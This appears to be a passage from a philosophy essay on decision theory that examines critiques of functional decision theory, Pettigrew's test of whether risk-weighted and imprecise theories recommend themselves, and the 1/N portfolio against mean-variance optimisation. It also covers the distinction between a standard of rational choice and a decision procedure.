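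In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So functional decision theory tells him to have children. A follower of CDT in the same position has no children and is happier. The man gives up his happiness because his father used the same theory, not to protect a benefit that his own disposition brought him.

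Both critics also doubt that functional decision theory gives definite advice. The agent has to consider what would happen if its decision rule gave a different output. The rule's actual output is a mathematical fact, so this means supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so Schwarz says that on such a supposition the box could equally well contain a million dollars, nothing or a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of these suppositions and call this the theory's main drawback. They note that mathematicians reason well about unproved claims, some of which must be false. That gives some hope of an account, but it is easier to reason about a claim that might be true than to suppose one that cannot be true.

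MacAskill questions what makes two things follow the same rule. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the sign means in that country, and he thinks no deeper fact settles the question. A predictor might also know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running anyone's decision rule, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. If we gradually made her method more like a simulation, the advice would have to switch at some point, even though each step was tiny.

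MacAskill prefers to keep CDT and use it to assess dispositions as well as acts. A hitchhiker who is a payer then has the right disposition but still acts wrongly when she pays. Parfit would call this rational irrationality, a phrase MacAskill avoids because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational. This position is consistent, and it keeps the man away from the bomb. Its drawback, as in the toxin puzzle, is that the hitchhiker may be unable to become a payer while she still believes that paying is wrong.

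Gauthier's narrower principle comes closer to what most people would say. It implies that the hitchhiker should pay, since she is better off than if she had never planned to. It also implies that the person facing the mugger should keep her $100 after seeing tails, even if she had planned to pay, because by then the plan has brought her nothing. But a predictor who knew she reasoned this way would never give her the $10,000, so if she heard about the game before the toss, she would pay up to $4,950 to change how she reasons.

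## Risk-averse and imprecise theories that would not choose themselves

Parfit's hitchhiker gains by changing how she chooses because the driver responds to what she is like. But a follower of risk-weighted expected utility theory can want a different way of choosing just because she doesn't know which problem she will face, even if nobody is predicting her and nothing she decides affects the problems she will meet.

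Pettigrew built a test on this possibility, first in a 2022 blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories*, and then in a 2023 draft. Rival theories disagree about how far good results in some decisions make up for bad results in others, so Pettigrew weighs the results by the standards of the theory being tested. We treat ways of choosing as the options in a further decision, apply the theory to that decision, and see whether it permits choosing in the way it recommends.

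In the draft, the options are whole decision theories. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, replace them with picking strategies, each of which selects one option from every decision problem the agent might face. A strategy's utility in a given problem and state is the utility of the option it selects there. An agent with credences about both the state of the world and which problem she will face can compare strategies as she would any other gambles. A strategy follows a theory if it never selects an option the theory forbids.

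In his lecture, Pettigrew distinguishes two ways a decision theory can fail to recommend itself. A theory is strongly self-undermining if it forbids every strategy that follows it, and weakly self-undermining if it forbids some of them. If it permits all of them, it is strongly self-recommending. He explains the difference in terms of delegation. If your theory is strongly self-undermining, you should not let anyone who shares your theory and attitudes choose for you. If it is only weakly self-undermining, you may let some of these people choose for you but not others. Whether a theory fails also depends on the agent's attitudes and the problems she expects to face, so the same theory can fail for one person and pass for another.

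### A bet at an unknown price

In the lecture's example, an agent can buy a bet on Paolini at an unknown price t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The bet pays 1 unit of utility if Paolini wins, and the agent's credence that she will win is p. The agent considers strategies of buying whenever the price is below some limit q. Other strategies can be ignored, because buying at the lowest prices gives the agent the same chance of winning as buying at an equally likely set of higher prices, and costs less.

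Under expected utility theory, the bet is worth p − t at price t, so she buys below p. Before she knows the price, a strategy with limit q is worth

∫₀^q (p − t) dt = pq − q²/2

This changes at the rate p − q as the limit rises, so it is highest when q = p. The best strategy to choose beforehand is therefore the one she would follow after hearing the price.

Now suppose she uses risk-weighted expected utility with r(x) = x², and p is 1/2. If she buys the bet at price t, her worst outcome is −t, and she has a 1/2 chance of getting 1 more. The bet is worth −t + 0.25 to her, so she buys when t is below 0.25. To value a strategy in advance, she starts with its worst result, −q, and adds each small improvement multiplied by the square of her probability of doing at least that well. The improvements fall into three ranges.

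1. Between −q and 0, her probability of getting more than −q + v is 1 − v/2. This range adds ∫₀^q (1 − v/2)² dv = q − q²/2 + q³/12.
2. Between 0 and 1 − q, her probability of getting more is always q/2. This range adds (1 − q)q²/4.
3. Between 1 − q and 1, her probability of getting more than 1 − w is w/2. This range adds ∫₀^q (w/2)² dw = q³/12.

The total is −q²/4 − q³/12, which is negative for every limit above 0.

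| Limit | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never buy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.094 | −0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.073 |

The strategy of buying below 0.25 is worth about −0.017 to her, and never buying is worth 0, so she should want someone who never buys to choose for her. But if she learns the price is 0.10, buying the bet is worth 0.15 to her, and she buys it. Her theory rules out the strategy of acting on it at each price, so it is strongly self-undermining here.

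This happens because her risk function gives very little weight to small chances of winning. Once she knows the price, she has a 1/2 chance of winning, which gets a weight of 1/4, and losing gets the other 3/4. Before she knows the price, the strategy with a limit of 0.25 gives her a 1/8 chance of winning and a 1/8 chance of losing. Winning then gets a weight of 1/64 and losing gets 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64, so losing counts fifteen times as much as winning instead of three times.

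At other credences, the same steps give the strategy a value of q²(p² + p − 1) + q³(1 − 2p − p²)/3. With p = 0.8, the best price limit to set in advance is about 0.71, but once she hears the price she would buy only below 0.64, so she should want someone less cautious to choose for her. According to the lecture handout, every risk function except the neutral one fails at every credence in this example. But r(x) = x² does not fail at p = √3 − 1, or about 0.73, where both limits are about 0.54. This exception does little to defend the theory, because the two limits differ again if her credence is slightly higher or lower.

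### Instructions to a stockbroker

A case in Pettigrew and colleagues shows that the failure isn't limited to one risk function. It uses the same sums of money as the problem in which Rhoda refused a bonus, so we can reuse her utilities and risk function. Rhoda may get to choose between two investments. Safe pays a million, and Risky pays five million, or nothing if a company goes bust. Her credence that the company will go bust is 1/11. She values Risky at about 1.65 and Safe at 1, so she would choose Risky.

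Suppose instead that she has to leave instructions for her stockbroker. There is an 11% chance that the investments will be on offer, and otherwise she will receive a million. If she tells the broker to choose Safe, she is certain of a million. If she tells him to choose Risky, she gets the gamble she earlier valued at 0.9901, just below the value of 1 for a certain million. So she tells him to choose Safe, although she would choose Risky herself in the same circumstances.

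Pettigrew and colleagues argue that a similar case arises for every theory that endorses the Allais preferences. If the theory ranks Safe above Risky when the options are the investments themselves, they replace the million she would otherwise receive with nothing. The other half of the Allais pattern then leads her to tell the broker to choose Risky. If the theory ranks Safe and Risky equally, adding a pound to Risky usually breaks the tie. The argument assumes that a theory's recommendations depend only on probabilities and utilities, not on whether the options are investments or instructions.

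Any violation of Independence produces the same result. Suppose a theory prefers a₁ to a₂, but reverses this preference when each is mixed with the same chance of b. Someone who follows the theory, and who has that chance of receiving b and will otherwise choose between a₁ and a₂, will prefer the strategy that picks a₂. Expected utility theory satisfies Independence and is strongly self-recommending, provided that acts don't affect the states and aren't evidence about them. If each pick has the highest expected utility in its own problem, no other strategy can have a higher average expected utility across the problems.

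### When credences are ranges

The test also applies to rules for agents with a range of credences, like the tennis bettor whose credence in a Paolini win ran from 0.3 to 0.7. Γ-Maximin ranks options by their lowest expected utility in the range. E-Admissibility permits any option that is best at some credence in the range. A third rule, Maximality, forbids an option only if a single alternative is better at every credence in the range.

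Suppose this bettor can choose a bet that pays 1 if Paolini wins, a bet that pays 1 if she loses, or 0.45 for certain. At every credence, at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more, so E-Admissibility forbids the certain amount. But each bet is worth only 0.3 at one end of the range, so neither is better than 0.45 at every credence, and Maximality permits all three options.

In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew reported that E-Admissibility, Maximality and Γ-Maximin all fail the test. The only rule for ranges that passed was to use the midpoint, which in practice is the same as having an exact credence. The 2025 article revises this. E-Admissibility and Maximality fail only weakly, because they permit some of the strategies that follow them, but Γ-Maximin can fail strongly. The lecture a few months earlier had listed all three as failing weakly.

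The case against Γ-Maximin uses Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent faces one of two choices.

| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: E | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| First choice: F | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| Second choice: E | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
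| Second choice: F | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Under Γ-Maximin she should take E in the first choice and F in the second, and many people do the same, avoiding the option that depends on the unknown proportion each time. But suppose she thinks she is equally likely to face either choice. Whatever the colour of the ball, the strategy that follows Γ-Maximin averages £5 over the two choices, and the opposite strategy averages £6. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the only strategy that follows it.

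The bet at an unknown price shows how E-Admissibility and Maximality differ from this. If her credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, both rules require her to buy below 0.3 and decline above 0.7. At prices in between, she may do either. If she sticks to a single price limit in that range, her strategy maximises expected utility for one of her credences, so both rules permit it. Suppose instead that she declines between 0.3 and 0.5 and buys between 0.5 and 0.7. Both rules permit each of these choices on its own, but they forbid the strategy. If she bought in the lower band instead of the upper one, she would have the same chance of winning and pay 0.2 less on average for each bet, so the change has higher expected utility on every credence in the range.

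She can't solve the problem by tossing a fair coin whenever the price is in the middle band. If her range runs from a to b, tossing a coin has an expected utility of

p(a + b)/2 − (a² + b²)/4

at credence p. Buying only below the midpoint of the range is worth

p(a + b)/2 − (a + b)²/8

The second amount is larger by (b − a)²/8, which is 0.02 here and doesn't depend on p. So both rules also forbid tossing a coin. The 2023 draft assumed that something would settle ties, which partly explains why these rules did worse there.

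A follower of E-Admissibility therefore has to coordinate her picks across problems, as if she had chosen one credence from her range and applied it throughout. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how this differs from permissivism, the view that evidence often allows several exact credences and each person should have one of them. They suggest that someone with a range still regards some options as impossible to compare, while someone with an exact credence would rank them. A strategy of refusing the bet at 0.4 and buying it at 0.6 is plainly silly, even for someone who will hear only one price. So she has reason to coordinate her picks even when she will face only one problem, though this may seem odd.

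Maximality demands coordination less often. In the urn case, both rules permit either option in each choice taken separately. Many people take E first and F second, but no single credence about the black balls supports that strategy. So if she thinks the two choices are equally likely, both rules forbid it. But if she is only 10% confident of facing the first choice, no alternative strategy is better at every credence, and Maximality permits all four.

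A weak failure is also less serious if we understand the rules as giving partial advice. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) points out that the options a rule doesn't reject may simply be ones that the available information doesn't let us choose between. On this reading, E-Admissibility left open both declining at 0.4 and buying at 0.6 without approving them, and its verdict on strategies is a reason not to combine them.

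### What passing is worth

Maximin passes the test, although it led the tennis bettor to miss a guaranteed pound. It ranks strategies by their worst result across all problems and states. A rival strategy could rank higher only by selecting an option with a better worst outcome in the problem where Maximin does worst, but Maximin already selects the option with the best worst outcome there. For example, someone who follows Maximin never buys the bet when its price is unknown. Any other strategy might lose her money, so she would not want to choose differently.

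Even the tennis bets don't make Maximin self-undermining if the bettor will face only one of them and doesn't know which. In the original story, she could have covered her loss on one bet with her winnings on the other. With only one bet, she could lose £1 by taking it, so declining is still the best strategy by her rule.

However, Maximin passes easily. If the agent might face a choice in which every option could lead to the worst possible outcome, every strategy has the same worst result, and Maximin permits them all. A theory that permitted every option would also pass. Passing doesn't make Maximin any more sensible as a rule for individual decisions. Someone who follows it would take £1 for certain over a gamble with a 1% chance of 99p and a 99% chance of £10 trillion.

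Expected utility theory's success is more impressive, because the theory forbids most options and permits only strategies that are almost certain to follow it. But it recommends itself whatever the agent's credences are, even if no evidence supports them. Pettigrew accepts that passing the test isn't enough to make a theory correct, and uses it only to eliminate theories that fail.

### Whether a failing theory can be correct

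Pettigrew and colleagues give a short argument that no self-undermining theory can be correct.

1. Suppose a theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly those options that are impermissible.
2. The theory forbids the option of picking as it recommends.
3. So it is impermissible to pick as the theory recommends.
4. But it can't be impermissible to pick as the correct theory of rational choice recommends.

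The theory therefore isn't correct. Someone might reject the fourth step because a correct theory could be too hard to use or harmful to try to follow. Parfit's self-effacing theories have defects of this sort. But Rhoda's theory forbids its own strategy even if she can follow it perfectly and trying to do so has no bad effects.

The argument still has a gap. The second step is about choosing from a list of strategies, while the fourth is most plausible as a claim about choosing from the options in front of Rhoda. If she can instruct the broker, she tells him to choose Safe and has no further choice to make. If she can't, she chooses Risky when the offer comes. She obeys her theory in both cases, so its verdicts don't contradict one another. Fullhart argues more generally, in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, that philosophers are wrong to reject a theory just because following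 it leads to avoidable results that are bad by the theory's own aims.

Pettigrew and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on this step. When Rhoda faces the investments, her theory recommends Risky. It also implies that, if she could have decided in advance how to choose, she should have decided on Safe. She might reasonably wonder which recommendation to trust. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his judgement or his desires, but Rhoda expects her utilities and her credence about the company to stay the same. Pettigrew and colleagues compare her theory to a consumer magazine imagined by David Lewis, which rates a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable, so that nobody can completely trust its other ratings.

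Buchak's defence of risk-weighting suggests an answer for Rhoda. Buchak holds that the value of a gamble depends on its overall shape, so part of a gamble has no fixed value apart from the rest. In advance, Risky gives Rhoda only a 10% chance of improving on a million, and her risk function reduces the weight of that chance to 1%. Once the investments are on offer, the chance is 10/11 and its weight is about 83%. On this view, Rhoda is evaluating two different gambles with the same attitude to risk.

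Buchak also explains when Rhoda can break up a decision into parts. In an example from Rachael Briggs, someone can buy a frozen yogurt that might be cursed and might come with a free topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so Rhoda can consider the cursed and uncursed cases separately. She can't separate the cases with and without a topping, because their outcomes overlap. The outcomes of the Paolini bet at different prices also overlap, since she could win or lose at any price, so she can't find her best strategy by considering each price separately. Buchak accepts that this makes some decisions harder, but denies that it makes Rhoda irrational.

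This defence is consistent, and it shows that the test is less neutral than Pettigrew hoped. He wanted to avoid a stalemate between people who trust Independence and people who trust the Allais preferences. But every violation of Independence leads to a failure of the test, so anyone who has a good defence of the violation can also use it to defend the failure. The test can still persuade people who have no firm view about Independence, because it is easier to see what is wrong with distrusting your own future choices than with violating an axiom.

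### Sticking to the chosen strategy

A resolute Rhoda would remove the conflict by choosing Safe when the investments are on offer, because she would have selected that strategy in advance. But resoluteness has odd results when an agent must choose a strategy before learning the price of a bet. If the bet pays £1 at even odds, a resolute agent with Rhoda's risk function values it at 24 pence once she knows the price, yet she declines it even at a penny, only because the price might have been higher.

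Her best strategy also depends on how many problems it covers. If she expects thousands of independent bets of this kind and sets one price limit for all of them, her average result will almost certainly be close to its expected value. Her attitude to risk then hardly matters, and the best limit is close to 50 pence. For a single bet, she should never buy if she plans without knowing the price, but should buy below 25 pence if she knows it. A resolute agent needs some reason to plan for one of these sets of problems rather than another. Policy theorists faced a similar question about when a policy should start.

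Resoluteness suits E-Admissibility better. Someone who follows E-Admissibility only has to select one credence from her range and keep using it, and she will never pick an option that the theory forbids when she faces that decision problem by itself. Pettigrew observes that her view then amounts to a form of permissivism about exact credences. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made ranges seem to guide action differently from exact credences.

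Another way to avoid the conflict is to let Rhoda's credences change when she learns which problem she faces. She would choose Safe if her credence that the company will go bust rose above 29%, since Risky would then be worth less than 1. But her credence was 9%, and being offered the investments is no evidence about the company. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one could reply this way, because several standard arguments for ordinary updating assume expected utility theory. They still consider it a major concession, and it would give Rhoda a credence that her evidence doesn't support.

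Supporters of risk-weighted theory present it as a theory of all decisions. A defender could also limit it to ordinary acts and exclude strategies, but would then have to explain why two decisions with the same probabilities and utilities should call for different rules. Rhoda's instructions to her broker are an ordinary act, so the theory would apply to them even with that limit.

### The problems one expects to face

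Whether a theory would choose itself can depend heavily on which decision problems the agent expects. If she is certain which problem she will face, every theory permits choosing itself. In the draft, Pettigrew considers someone who knows only that she will face two options and two states, with any utilities between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she has a credence of 0.3 in the first state and uses the risk function r(x) = x², she would do better by her own standards with a somewhat less risk-averse function, with an exponent between about 1.2 and 2. But if she expects a bet at an unknown price, then under some uneven probability distributions over that price she would do better with x^2.1, which is more risk-averse.

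The 2025 article extends the first kind of result. It covers nine credences, risk functions with exponents from 0.5 to 2, and 25 distributions of utilities. In every combination where the risk function isn't neutral, some other strategy is better by the agent's own standards. The failures are therefore hard to blame on specially chosen numbers like those in Rhoda's case. But Pettigrew and colleagues say they have no general proof, so a defender of risk-weighting can still hope that the failures don't arise for the decision problems people actually expect to face.

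One answer to this defence is that a single failure reveals an inconsistency, even if nobody ever faces the decision that exposes it. People often defend sure-loss arguments similarly, saying that the bookmaker only illustrates a conflict already present in the agent's preferences. This answer is awkward for Pettigrew, who complained that sure-loss arguments cover only one sequence of decisions. It works better against the claim that risk-weighting is always rational than against someone's decision to use it. If Rhoda's own expectations about future problems give her no reason to choose differently, she has no practical reason to give up her theory just because other expectations would give her one.

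### When choosing a strategy changes the problem

All these results assume that an agent's acts don't affect the states and aren't evidence about them. In the lecture, Pettigrew raises the worry that every theory for problems where this assumption doesn't hold may be self-undermining, and he leaves the question open. The earlier cases suggest the worry is serious. CDT fails in Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT both fail in the hitchhiker's case, and even functional decision theory fails if someone threatens to burn its followers.

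If every theory fails in some such case, the argument that a self-undermining theory can't be correct would rule out every theory of rational choice. To avoid this, Pettigrew and colleagues suggest a narrower principle, that the correct theory should permit its own strategy at least when adopting a strategy neither affects nor provides evidence about which problems arise or what their options are worth. The principle doesn't cover a follower of CDT who pays to become a one-boxer, because she gets a better set of boxes by doing so. Rhoda's case is covered, since her instructions to the broker don't change her chance of being offered the investments or the company's chance of going bust.

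The restriction has a good rationale. If an agent's strategy affects which problems she will face, she may prefer another strategy only because it would bring her better problems. If it doesn't, she must prefer the other strategy for the choices it involves, which are choices her theory forbids. But the restricted test no longer helps us choose between CDT and EDT, because they disagree only where acts are evidence about states.

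## The equal-split portfolio: a sound theory that is a poor procedure

Pettigrew's test leaves out cognitive limits, so Rhoda applies her theory without mistakes when she compares instructions for her stockbroker. Real investors have to estimate the numbers their theory takes as input, and calculating the best portfolio from those estimates can leave them worse off than following a rule of thumb.

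The economist Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that investors judge a portfolio by the mean and variance of its return. The mean is what they can expect to earn, and the variance measures how widely the return may swing. If they know these figures for each asset and how closely the assets move together, they can calculate the portfolio that best balances mean against variance. Under some assumptions, such as normally distributed returns, this portfolio also maximises expected utility for an investor who values each extra pound less than the last.

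The rule of thumb, which economists call 1/N, is to divide the money equally among the N assets available. Markowitz apparently did something similar with his retirement savings. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a passage in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports that Markowitz split them 50-50 because he wanted to avoid regrets.

### Fourteen models against one rule

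DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models on seven sets of market data. The models included the basic mean-variance calculation and extensions meant to reduce the effect of estimation errors. For each month, they estimated a model's inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months and recorded how the resulting portfolio did next, so they always judged a model on returns that had not been used in the calculation.

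They used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. Turnover is the amount she has to trade to keep her money divided as the model recommends.

No model was consistently better than the equal split on any of these measures. DeMiguel and colleagues conclude that errors in the estimates more than cancel the gains from optimal diversification. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

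The Sharpe ratio and the certainty-equivalent return both depend on the mean and variance of returns, the two quantities Markowitz told investors to care about. The equal split therefore did about as well as the optimised portfolios by the optimisers' own standard. Anyone who uses this result to criticise the optimisers' calculations has to accept that standard.

### Small errors and large bets

A small example shows how the calculation goes wrong. Two share funds each have a true expected return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. Their returns have a correlation of 0.9, so they mostly rise and fall together. An investor scores a portfolio by its expected return minus its variance. She puts a fraction 1/2 + x of her money in the first fund and 1/2 − x in the second. If d is the first fund's advantage in expected return, and the two average 6%, her score is

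0.022 + dx − 0.008x²

This is highest when x = d/0.016. The funds are in fact equally good, so d is 0 and the equal split is best. But suppose past returns suggest 7% for the first fund and 5% for the second. She then takes d to be 0.02 and calculates that x should be 1.25. This means putting 175% of her money in the first fund and raising the extra 75% by selling the second short, which means selling borrowed shares in it.

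| | Score she expects | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Calculated portfolio | 0.0345 | 0.0095 |

The calculated portfolio is worse than the equal split by her own standard, even though it looks better to her. Ten years of data would produce an error at least this large nearly half the time. The calculation magnifies the error because the funds are so alike. Swapping one for the other seems to add little risk, so a small apparent advantage justifies a very large bet. If the funds' returns had been uncorrelated, the same error would have led only to a split of 62.5% and 37.5%.

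The example also shows why optimisers need so much data. Suppose the first fund is better by D. The equal split then falls short of the best score by D²/0.032, while the portfolio calculated from n years of data falls short by 0.25/n on average. So the calculation does better only when n is greater than 0.008/D², which is 20 years if one fund is better by two percentage points and 80 years if it is better by one. This assumes that she knows the variances and the correlation exactly. With 25 assets, she would have to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations.

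Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, give a formula for the general case. Let S be the best possible Sharpe ratio and η the number of assets divided by the number of months of data. When both numbers are large, the basic calculated portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of about

S × √((1 − η) / (1 + η/S²))

If the best possible portfolio of 25 assets has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.144, close to the S&P 500's, a portfolio calculated from 120 months of data achieves about 27% of that ratio. Yuan and Zhou consider it quite possible that the equal split achieves 85%, in which case the calculation would need about 3,200 months of data to match it. They also prove that the equal split approaches the best portfolio as the number of assets grows, provided that a single factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away.

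### Whether the inputs were to blame

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replies that the fault lies in using short runs of recent returns as forecasts. Collins repeats the paper's example from February 2009, when the S&P 500's return over the previous 60 months was −5.66% and a major bond index returned about 3%. Someone who expected those returns to continue would have had no reason to hold risky shares, but no sensible investor would have used them as a forecast.

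According to Reasonable Deviations' reading notes, *In Defense of Optimisation* compared optimised portfolios with the equal split on 13 datasets, some going back to 1926. It set expected returns in three simple ways: giving every asset the same expected return, estimating a premium for each asset's risk, or averaging all the past data available. With inputs like these, the optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split. In a 2025 piece with the same title, the same authors add that preferring the equal split implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless.

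That goes too far, since information can have some value and still be too unreliable to justify an optimiser's bets. But Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, find that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising. Collins doubts that they show that investors have this ability. He also cites work suggesting that most claims for optimisers come from researchers who had already seen how the data turned out.

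Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original test on six datasets running to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset and measure. However, with a ten-year window, the optimisers and other rivals from the original study had a significantly better Sharpe ratio than the equal split in 19 cases, up from 5 in that study, and a significantly better certainty-equivalent return in 12, up from 2. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to more volatile markets. The 19 cases come from 72 comparisons at the 10% significance level, so about seven could be due to chance.

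They also tested the optimisers with all the data available at each date instead of only the last ten years. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios, after trading costs, for the equal split and the basic mean-variance calculation on four of the datasets.

| | Equal split | Calculated from last ten years | Calculated from all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industries | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.395 |
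| S&P 500 sectors | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| International indexes | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.149 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.374 |

With more data on the industries, the same calculation went from doing much worse than the equal split to doing much better. This supports Kritzman and colleagues, but the result for the S&P 500 sectors doesn't. The calculation was also unstable. With ten years of data on the industries, following it meant trading about 154 times the portfolio's value in an average month, compared with about 2% of the portfolio's value for the equal split.

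Kritzman and colleagues in effect blame the investor's beliefs rather than the rule. They are right that Markowitz's theory doesn't require investors to treat a short-run average as a known fact. An investor with reasonable credences would allow for the chance that her two funds were equally good, and maximising expected utility would then usually keep her much closer to an equal split. But the procedure of estimating returns and then optimising as if the estimates were exact is still open to criticism. Every investor's estimates contain errors, and an error of two percentage points that lowers the optimiser's score by more than half has no effect on the equal splitter's score.

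### A standard of choice and a way of choosing

Moral philosophers had already separated these two targets of criticism. Act-utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics object that people can't calculate this in practice. In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) replies that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions.

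A Polish version of the article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales 1973), sets out the objections in detail. If you stop to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with those of leaving him, you have in effect chosen to leave him. A stronger objection begins with someone who must do either A or B.

1. To find out which is better, he has to calculate. But calculating is itself something he could do or not do, so it is a third option, C.
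2. He should therefore compare A, B and C. Making that comparison is a fourth option, D.
3. He should then consider whether to do D, and so on without end.

Utilitarians usually answer that we can rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping promises. The critics reply that we would still have to work out in each case whether to follow the rule, which restarts the regress.

The regress depends on the premise that an act is right only if the agent has first calculated that it is. The utilitarian standard does not imply this. If someone dives in at once and saves a drowning man, they have done the right thing without calculating, and stopping to calculate would have been wrong because of its consequences.

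Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, bases an ideal of character on this distinction. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading a life that in fact has good consequences, but not to any particular way of making decisions. If constantly weighing consequences would spoil her friendships, she has a reason, by her own standard, not to do it.

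The distinction carries over to decision theory. Thoma and others treat expected utility theory as a standard, that is, as a claim about rational acts. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, defends the theory in this role. She grants that people have limited information and cognitive capacity. But an ideal agent's expected utility gives an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with the same information, and researchers can use it to measure how far real decisions fall short.

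But an upper limit isn't always a fair standard for blame. Suppose someone has ten seconds to accept or refuse an even-odds bet that the thousandth digit of pi is odd. An ideal agent would be certain of the digit, because it follows from mathematics. If expected utility theory requires the bettor to have an ideal agent's credences, then one of her two choices is a mistake under the theory, although she has no time to find out which. Here a cognitive limit gives us a reason to question the standard. A defender can reply that one choice was still better, and that we can excuse her for missing it.

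The portfolio tests also seem to weaken Bermúdez's view that a theory which can't guide deliberation has no authority as a standard. DeMiguel and colleagues used the Sharpe ratio to compare ways of investing, and an investor can follow their results without calculating a variance. The standard then guides her choice of procedure, though it would be a poor guide if she tried to apply it to each purchase.

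### Judging procedures directly

Gigerenzer has spent much of his career assessing procedures in this way. He calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational when it suits the structure of the environment where people use it. On this view, whether the equal split is rational depends on where people use it. It tends to do well when there are many assets, little data and returns that are hard to predict. Yuan and Zhou's theorem adds a more exact condition, that one factor drives all the returns.

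Gigerenzer accepts that mean-variance optimisation is best when the risks are known, but objects to using it when they aren't. He also admits that the equal split leaves important questions open, such as how many assets to include. The rule also doesn't specify whether to count individual assets or kinds of asset. In Collins's example of two bonds and three stocks, an investor puts 60% of her money in stocks if she counts five assets, but 50% if she counts two kinds.

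A more formal programme comes from computer science. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue that perfect rationality is the wrong goal for a designer, because no real machine can always find the best act in time. They ask instead which program is best for a given machine. If M is the machine, E the environment and L(M) the set of programs that M can run, a program is bounded optimal when it maximises

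V(M running l, E) over all programs l in L(M)

V is the expected utility of everything the machine then does, including anything it does too late. One illustration is an automatic mail sorter. Suppose a letter passes the sorter every second. One program reads an address in 0.4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. Another takes 1.5 seconds and is right 99% of the time. The slower program never finishes before the letter has gone, so the faster one is better. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program finishes in 0.75 seconds and becomes the better choice.

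Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove, since even a tiny speedup can show that a program wasn't the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker version. A program satisfies it if, for sufficiently complex problems, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine.

This approach avoids the regress in Bales because the designer compares the programs beforehand and the machine runs the best one. The designer's work also takes time, so she must decide when to stop looking for better programs. But she can stop without first proving that stopping is best, just as the swimmer can dive in without first proving that he should.

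Both research programmes need some measure of success. Russell and Subramanian use expected utility, so their work applies expected utility theory to programs instead of acts and doesn't compete with it as a standard. Gigerenzer often measures success by accurate prediction or money earned, which leaves him freer to disagree with the theory. In the portfolio case, however, his argument relies on the optimisers' performance measures.

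### Faults that only a procedure can have

A procedure can have several faults that a standard can't. It can cost more than it gains. If an adviser charges £300 to find a portfolio that is worth £200 more to an investor than the equal split, the investor does better not to ask. A procedure can also be too slow, as in the examples of the drowning man and the mail sorter, or turn small mistakes in its inputs into large mistakes in its output. Finally, it may never finish. The man in Damascus would never stop deliberating if he reconsidered under CDT every time he changed his mind.

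By contrast, the claim that the best portfolio is the one with the highest expected utility can be false, but it takes no time and uses no data. Any difficulty in applying it lies in the procedures people currently have for doing so, and someone may invent a better one.

All these faults may really be faults in acts. The adviser's fee makes hiring him a bad choice, and the slow program sorts letters badly. Two procedures that always give the same answer can still differ in merit if one takes a second and the other takes a week. But if running a procedure is itself an act, as the regress argument assumes, the slower one involves a worse act. Likewise, on Russell and Subramanian's measure, two programs have the same value if they make a machine do the same things at the same times, whatever happens inside. Costs such as electricity count only if the measure of utility includes them.

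Sensitivity to error is harder to reduce to bad acts. In a lucky decade, the two funds' past returns are nearly equal, and the calculation produces a sensible portfolio. No single purchase then shows the fault, which lies in what the procedure would have recommended if the data had been different. We can describe this fault in terms of acts only by considering all the portfolios the procedure might have produced and how likely each was, so measuring it requires a probability for each possible set of data.

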